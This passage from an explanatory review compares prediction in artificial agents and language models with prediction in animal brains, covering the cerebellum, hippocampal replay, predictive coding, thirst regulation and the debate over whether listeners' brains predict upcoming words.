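The sender's response also depended on whether a correction would help. An error at the first of the three steps tested made the sender 36 percentage points more likely to speak. An error at the third step, when the partner usually had the information already, made it only 3 points more likely. To measure the benefit of a correction, the researchers replaced the sender's response to an error with a symbol from another episode. When the error came at the second step, the partner's actions were 7.9 percentage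 points more accurate with the real correction than with the substitute.

A fixed reflex to repeat the last message could explain some of these results, so Wu and Xiao trained five more pairs of agents in which an agent's state sometimes changed partway through. When an error followed such a change, the agent almost always sent the symbol for its new state rather than repeating its old message or copying the faulty echo. The comparison required these three symbols to differ, so it was possible in only four of the five runs.

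These agents meet more of the requirements for the fifth claim than the language models do. They retain the intended message, compare it with the echo and act on any difference. The environment supplied the echo and the reward favored corrections, but the networks learned to make the comparison. The tests altered messages and echoes but did not alter the mismatch signal in the hidden state. Also, a correct echo is identical to the message, so the agents, unlike the fish, never have to predict an effect that differs from their action.

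## How biological prediction differs

The brain region that cancels the sensory effects of an electric fish's own pulses is wired much like the cerebellum, which calibrates movement in most vertebrates. Animals also use prediction to choose routes, interpret what they perceive and prepare the body for coming needs. These abilities depend on different parts of the brain, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

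### The cerebellum

People wearing prism glasses that shift their view to one side miss when they throw at a target. With practice they learn to hit it, and when they take the glasses off, they miss to the opposite side. A deliberate correction would stop when the glasses came off, so practice must have changed how the brain turns what it sees into a throw. In 1996, Thomas Martin and colleagues found that patients with damage to certain parts of the cerebellum, or to its inputs, adapted poorly or not at all.

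In the standard theory, each output cell in the cerebellum's outer layer receives two kinds of input. Many thousands of weak connections carry information about the state of the body and the latest motor commands, and a single strong fibre signals an error, such as a missed target. When the error signal arrives, the connections that were active shortly before it become weaker. The next time the same command goes out in the same situation, the cell responds differently and the movement changes.

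In prism adaptation, the cerebellum could be learning a forward model that predicts where a throw will go or an inverse model that supplies a better command. Either would correct the throw, so the adaptation doesn't show which one the cerebellum has learned. In Pezzulo and colleagues' account of reaching for an object, the cerebellum supplies predicted feedback that guides the hand along with feedback from the eyes.

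### The hippocampus

The hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, contains place cells that each fire mainly when the animal is in one spot. A researcher who records many of them can work out where a rat is, much as a probe reads a taxi's location from a network's hidden state. The decoded position sometimes differs from the rat's actual position. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when rats paused at a choice point in a maze, the decoded position swept ahead of the animal, down one path and then the other. During rest, place cells can also fire in the order of a whole route, which neuroscientists call replay.

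Forward sweeps are good candidates for the fourth of the five claims, because they include a path that the rat then rejects. But decoding a sweep doesn't show that the rat uses it to choose. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues used brief electrical pulses to cut short the bursts of activity in which replay occurs. The rats made more mistakes only when the correct turn depended on where they had just been. They evidently needed something in those bursts, but it may have been a memory of the last trip rather than a forecast of the next one. Pezzulo and colleagues connect sweeps and replay with both memory and planning.

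The same system can represent things other than places. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a sound changed in pitch, and released it when the sound reached a target pitch. Cells that normally respond to locations fired at particular pitches.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In the version that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below and passes that prediction down. The lower level passes back only the error, the part that the prediction didn't cover. Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, give the rule by which a level adjusts its estimate r. For a linear model, and without a term that limits overall activity, it is

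r_new = r + (k/σ²) Uᵀ(I − Ur) + (k/σ_td²)(r_td − r)

Here, I is the input from below, U is a table of weights that turns the estimate into a predicted input, and r_td is the estimate that the level above predicts. The constant k sets how fast the estimate changes. The variances σ² and σ_td² measure how unreliable the input and the prediction from above are, and the less reliable one has less influence.

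Suppose a level estimates the brightness of a wall, and U is 1. The level above predicts a brightness of 4, but the signal from the eyes is 10. If σ² is 1, σ_td² is 3 and k is 0.3, the estimate rises from 4 to 5.8, then to 6.88, and eventually settles at 8.5. If fog made the signal from the eyes less reliable, so that the two variances were swapped, the estimate would settle at 5.5. Both results are averages of 10 and 4 weighted by reliability, as Bayes' rule requires.

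The estimate approaches a fixed point, like the hidden state in many looped models. Under this rule, each level predicts the current activity of the level below, so "prediction" in this theory often concerns the present. The model anticipates the future only if it also predicts how things will change, as some extended versions do.

Experiments on rodents support the idea that the cortex signals prediction errors. When a mouse runs in a virtual environment and the scene fails to move as it should, cells in the upper layers of the visual cortex respond to the mismatch. If running always produces a particular sound, the auditory cortex learns to respond less to that sound. Evidence for the exact wiring is weaker. Jiang and Rao report only "some support" for the separate roles the theory assigns to different layers of the cortex.

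Researchers have compared predictive coding in humans with a rival theory, in which expectations sharpen the brain's representation of what it expects. *Prediction Errors but Not Sharpened Signals Simulate Multivoxel fMRI Patterns* (2016) tested 21 people who read a text cue and then heard distorted speech. Clearer speech increased the information about speech in part of the temporal cortex after an uninformative cue but reduced it after a matching cue, as one would expect if the region signals only what the cue did not predict.

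Alternatively, frontal areas might compare the incoming speech with the expectation and then signal temporal areas to stop processing, without ever sending predictions down. *Evidence for causal top-down frontal contributions to predictive processes in speech perception* (2017), a study of patients with frontal degeneration, acknowledges that such a stop signal could explain why temporal activity falls late when the cue matches the speech. But it doesn't explain why the patients had stronger connections from frontal to temporal areas.

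### Regulating the body in advance

An animal that drank until its blood returned to normal would drink too much, because water takes many minutes to reach the blood. In 2016, Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues recorded from neurons that drive thirst in mice. Drinking quietened these neurons long before the water could change the blood, and eating made them more active before the food could.

Pezzulo and colleagues describe allostatic control, in which the brain predicts what the body will need and prepares for it. The responses range from reflexes such as sweating to deliberate acts such as buying an umbrella. The simplest cases may not involve a forecast. If each swallow reduced thirst by a fixed amount, a mouse would stop drinking in time without predicting its later hydration, just as a plant can go dormant when the days grow short without representing winter. But a person who buys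 an umbrella on a dry day has to represent rain that hasn't fallen yet.

### Listeners' brains and language models

Several studies have directly compared language models with the brains of people listening to stories. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* that both constantly predict the next word and register surprise when the prediction is wrong. They first asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words of a podcast from the ten words before it. The guesses were right 28 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for always guessing "the". GPT-2 also tended to give a high probability to the words that people guessed most often (r = 0.79).

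Researchers played a podcast to nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on or in their brains, to find out whether people predict words without being asked to. They represented each word by 50 numbers that reflect its typical meaning, and fitted a linear model that predicts an electrode's signal from those numbers. Across 160 electrodes, the model worked best 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but it beat chance as early as 800 milliseconds before. When GPT-2's guess at the next word was wrong, the signal before the word matched the guess, and the signal afterwards matched the word the patients heard.

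In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) used fMRI scans of 304 people listening to stories to test whether the brain predicts beyond the next word. They predicted brain activity from GPT-2's hidden state at the current word, then added information about seven later words. This improved the fit by an average of 23 percent. The gain was largest when the last of the added words was eight words ahead, or about three seconds, and it peaked at slightly more distant words in frontal areas than in temporal areas.

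These results have a simpler explanation. Neighbouring words carry information about each other, so if the next word is "Holmes", the current one may well be "Sherlock". A statistical model that receives "Holmes" can therefore predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the brain made no prediction.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026), using magnetic recordings of brain activity (MEG) from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. As in the podcast study, the numbers for a word predicted brain activity before the word began, and did so better for more predictable words. The researchers then replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech. Both effects appeared again, both in this sound and in the sound of the original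 podcast. A recording can't predict its next word, so the statistical model must have used the links between words.

The statistical links between neighbouring words are hard to remove. Goldstein and colleagues showed that their effect persisted when they represented each word with random numbers and left out repeated pairs of neighbouring words, but Schönmann and colleagues found that the effect in the sound persisted too. They also subtracted from each word's numbers everything that a linear model could predict from the previous word. The remaining numbers still identified the word, so the statistical model could relearn which sounds tend to come before it. Researchers who train probes on neural networks face the same problem.

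The result for GPT-2's wrong guesses is harder to explain by links between words, but it doesn't rule that explanation out. GPT-2 bases its guess on the preceding words, so the guess may be more closely related to them than the surprising word that follows is. However, a reviewer of the Schönmann paper pointed out that the paper doesn't settle whether links between words explain the whole signal. To be evidence of prediction, the signal before a word would have to contain more information about that word than the earlier speech does.

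Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, used the same MEG recordings and the electrode recordings from the podcast study. The signal before a word remained after they removed the influence of the previous eight words from the numbers representing that word. But a model fitted to brain activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began could explain activity before the word for only the last 400 milliseconds or so, at most. They concluded that the brain does not activate its representation of a word in advance.

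They also looked for the fMRI effect in these faster recordings. Information about the next word improved the fit only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, when listeners were usually already hearing the next word. Information about the previous word helped immediately. They suggest that fMRI gave a different result because it measures slow changes in blood flow, and because the earlier analysis averaged words over 1.5 seconds.

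The journal eLife rated this evidence "incomplete". A reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that the brain may represent a predicted word differently from a heard one. A result from reasoning models gives this objection some support, since Kortukov and colleagues found that probes that recognised a behaviour in a finished answer were poor at forecasting it. Azizpour and colleagues reply that their test with future words should detect a prediction in any form that a linear model can read. But they gave GPT-2 only 50 tokens of context and left out words that the model splits into several tokens, which may be the richest in meaning. They plan to repeat the analysis with more context and all the words.

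Other replies do not answer the main objection. Samuel Nastase, who worked on the podcast study, notes in *Open reviews* (2025) that neither it nor the fMRI study split neighbouring moments of a recording between the training and test data. This answers a separate criticism, that such overlap inflates scores. A follow-up by Goldstein (2024) is more relevant. It found that in free conversation, the signals before probable and improbable words showed opposite patterns in listeners and speakers. Links between words should affect listeners and speakers in much the same way, although speakers are also preparing what to say.

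*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) tested language-model features on three sets of brain recordings, including the podcast. Only 67 of 432 results held up against both a baseline of nuisance factors and matched controls, and none of the 67 came from MEG.

There is better evidence that predictability affects how the brain processes a word. *The predictive brain* reports weaker responses to more predictable words in an audiobook, as many earlier studies did. But as Wang and Kuperberg (2024) explain, a response to a word shows how prediction affects processing, not the prediction itself. Experiments with designed sentences come closer to showing the prediction. In some, brain activity just before a highly predictable noun indicated whether the noun would refer to something animate. Those experiments included a one-second pause before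 the noun, which may have encouraged participants to guess.

Even if listeners predict words, they may not do it at every word as GPT-2 does. ESI (2026), a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt, reports that sentence syntax limits when and how far the brain predicts. The idea that brains and language models share next-word prediction remains influential. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review from September, still presents it as a finding. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, argues that correlations of this kind can't settle the question and calls for causal experiments. Research on language models has already moved from probes to interventions.

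### Time and delay

Pezzulo and colleagues accept that brains and language models both learn by predicting, but argue that animals do so in a very different way. They admit that nobody knows with confidence which features of animal learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. Experiments on artificial networks can help answer this question, because a feature can't be essential to anticipation if systems without it still anticipate.

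One difference is that an animal's surroundings keep changing while its brain works. Signals from its body arrive late, so it has to predict even where its limbs are now. A language model doesn't have to make up for such delays, because its text stays the same until the next token is added. In conversation, people reply with almost no gap, which Azizpour and colleagues regard as compelling evidence that listeners predict what is coming. A text chatbot usually waits for the whole message before replying.

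However, the delay in feedback comes from the task, and engineers can give a network a task with delays. Robots already have to act in a world that keeps moving, and the simulated six-legged robot used its predictions to correct its steps. Late feedback may explain why animals need forward models of their bodies, but a system can plan without it. The Sokoban agent plans its pushes even though the board stays still while it computes.

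### Learning from each error

A person wearing prism glasses can start to adapt after the first miss, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so its mistakes don't change them. Because bodies and surroundings change, a model that has stopped learning gradually becomes less accurate.

Recurrent networks can learn continuously. Gilra and Gerstner (2017), in *Predicting non-linear dynamics by stable local learning*, simulated networks of thousands of neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as real neurons do. A network and a simulated arm received the same random commands, which imitated the spontaneous movements of a baby, and the network learned to predict the arm's position and speed. The learning rule was

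change in weight = η × (recent error at the receiving neuron) × (recent activity of the sending neuron)

where η is the learning rate. Both quantities are available at the connection itself, so the network can learn as it runs, without storing a sequence and working backwards through it. The same method taught a network to imitate an oscillator over 50,000 simulated seconds, or nearly 14 hours. After the researchers switched off learning and the error signal, the network still predicted how the oscillator would respond to new inputs, though sometimes with the wrong timing.

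A language model can adapt without changing its weights. In Llama, a surprising token changes the model's confidence in the next one, and a correction in a conversation can affect everything the model writes afterwards. But this adaptation lasts only as long as the text remains in the model's context. Reinforcement learning agents learn from their own errors during training and usually stop learning when it ends. Animals learn from events as they happen and, if replay helps to consolidate memories, as many neuroscientists think, from stored experience too.

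### Choosing what to learn from

Pezzulo and colleagues call most AI training passive because someone other than the learner selects the data. They argue that a learner that acts for itself can see the results and choose the actions that will teach it most. For example, recordings of people handling cups carefully will rarely show a cup breaking, but a child who wants to know whether a cup is fragile can drop it.

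A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein supports this argument. In each pair of kittens, one walked around inside a patterned drum and pulled the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. When the researchers later lowered the kittens towards a surface, only those that had walked reached out their paws normally. But the riding kittens' own movements had hardly changed what they saw, so they may have needed to experience the results of their actions, whether or not they chose those actions freely.

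The Manhattan taxi networks suggest that a learner doesn't have to act to learn what actions do. None of them drove, but the one trained on random walks learned where most legal turns lead, apparently because its data contained enough different actions and their results. V-JEPA 2 similarly learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from recordings. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that active and passive learning may lead to similar representations of space.

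An agent that chooses its own actions may still get the right data more efficiently, especially in a world too large to explore at random. The Sokoban agent gathered its own data, and reasoning models do so in reinforcement learning, although only after pretraining on text written by others. Some agents also receive a reward for reaching situations they predict badly, a simple form of curiosity.

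### Activity without input

The worm C. elegans has fewer than 400 neurons. Pezzulo and colleagues analysed recordings of 109 of them in a worm that couldn't move, and found that the activity still passed through patterns that correspond to crawling forwards, reversing and turning. In other animals, hippocampal sequences and the activity of grid cells, which help to track position, can appear before the animal has explored anywhere. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that a brain begins with its own patterns and learns by matching them to the world, whereas an artificial network begins as a blank slate.

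Some artificial networks can also run without new input. The Sokoban agent improves its plan while researchers hold it still, and Dreamer learns from sequences it imagines. A network that Gilra and Gerstner trained on a chaotic system reproduced the system's general pattern without input, although its exact path soon diverged. A reasoning model can use the text it writes as input, but it does nothing between requests.

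Such activity isn't necessary for looking ahead, since Leela's chess network does so in a single run per position. Starting with useful patterns may matter more for how fast a system learns. A pretrained language model also has useful patterns when it begins reinforcement learning.

### Needs of its own

Pezzulo and colleagues argue that bodily needs such as hunger give animals goals from the beginning and determine which outcomes matter to them, while developers usually add goals to AI systems later. An animal therefore has reasons to look ahead even without instructions from others.

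Arguably, evolution imposed an animal's needs just as a developer imposes a reward, and either can train a system to anticipate. The Sokoban agent learned to plan from a score its designers chose. Animals and artificial agents may even use similar signals. Dopamine neurons seem to respond to the difference between expected and actual reward, which many reinforcement-learning algorithms also calculate.

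Designers can also give an agent something like a bodily need. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed defining reward as

reward = D(before) − D(after)

where D is the distance between the body's current state and its ideal state. Food is then rewarding to a hungry agent and not to a full one. Most current agents have nothing like this, and language models have no body to regulate. Animals also have to balance several needs at once. A bird deciding whether to leave cover in winter has to anticipate how the trip will affect its hunger, its temperature and its chance of meeting a hawk, whereas the Sokoban agent only has to maximise a single score.
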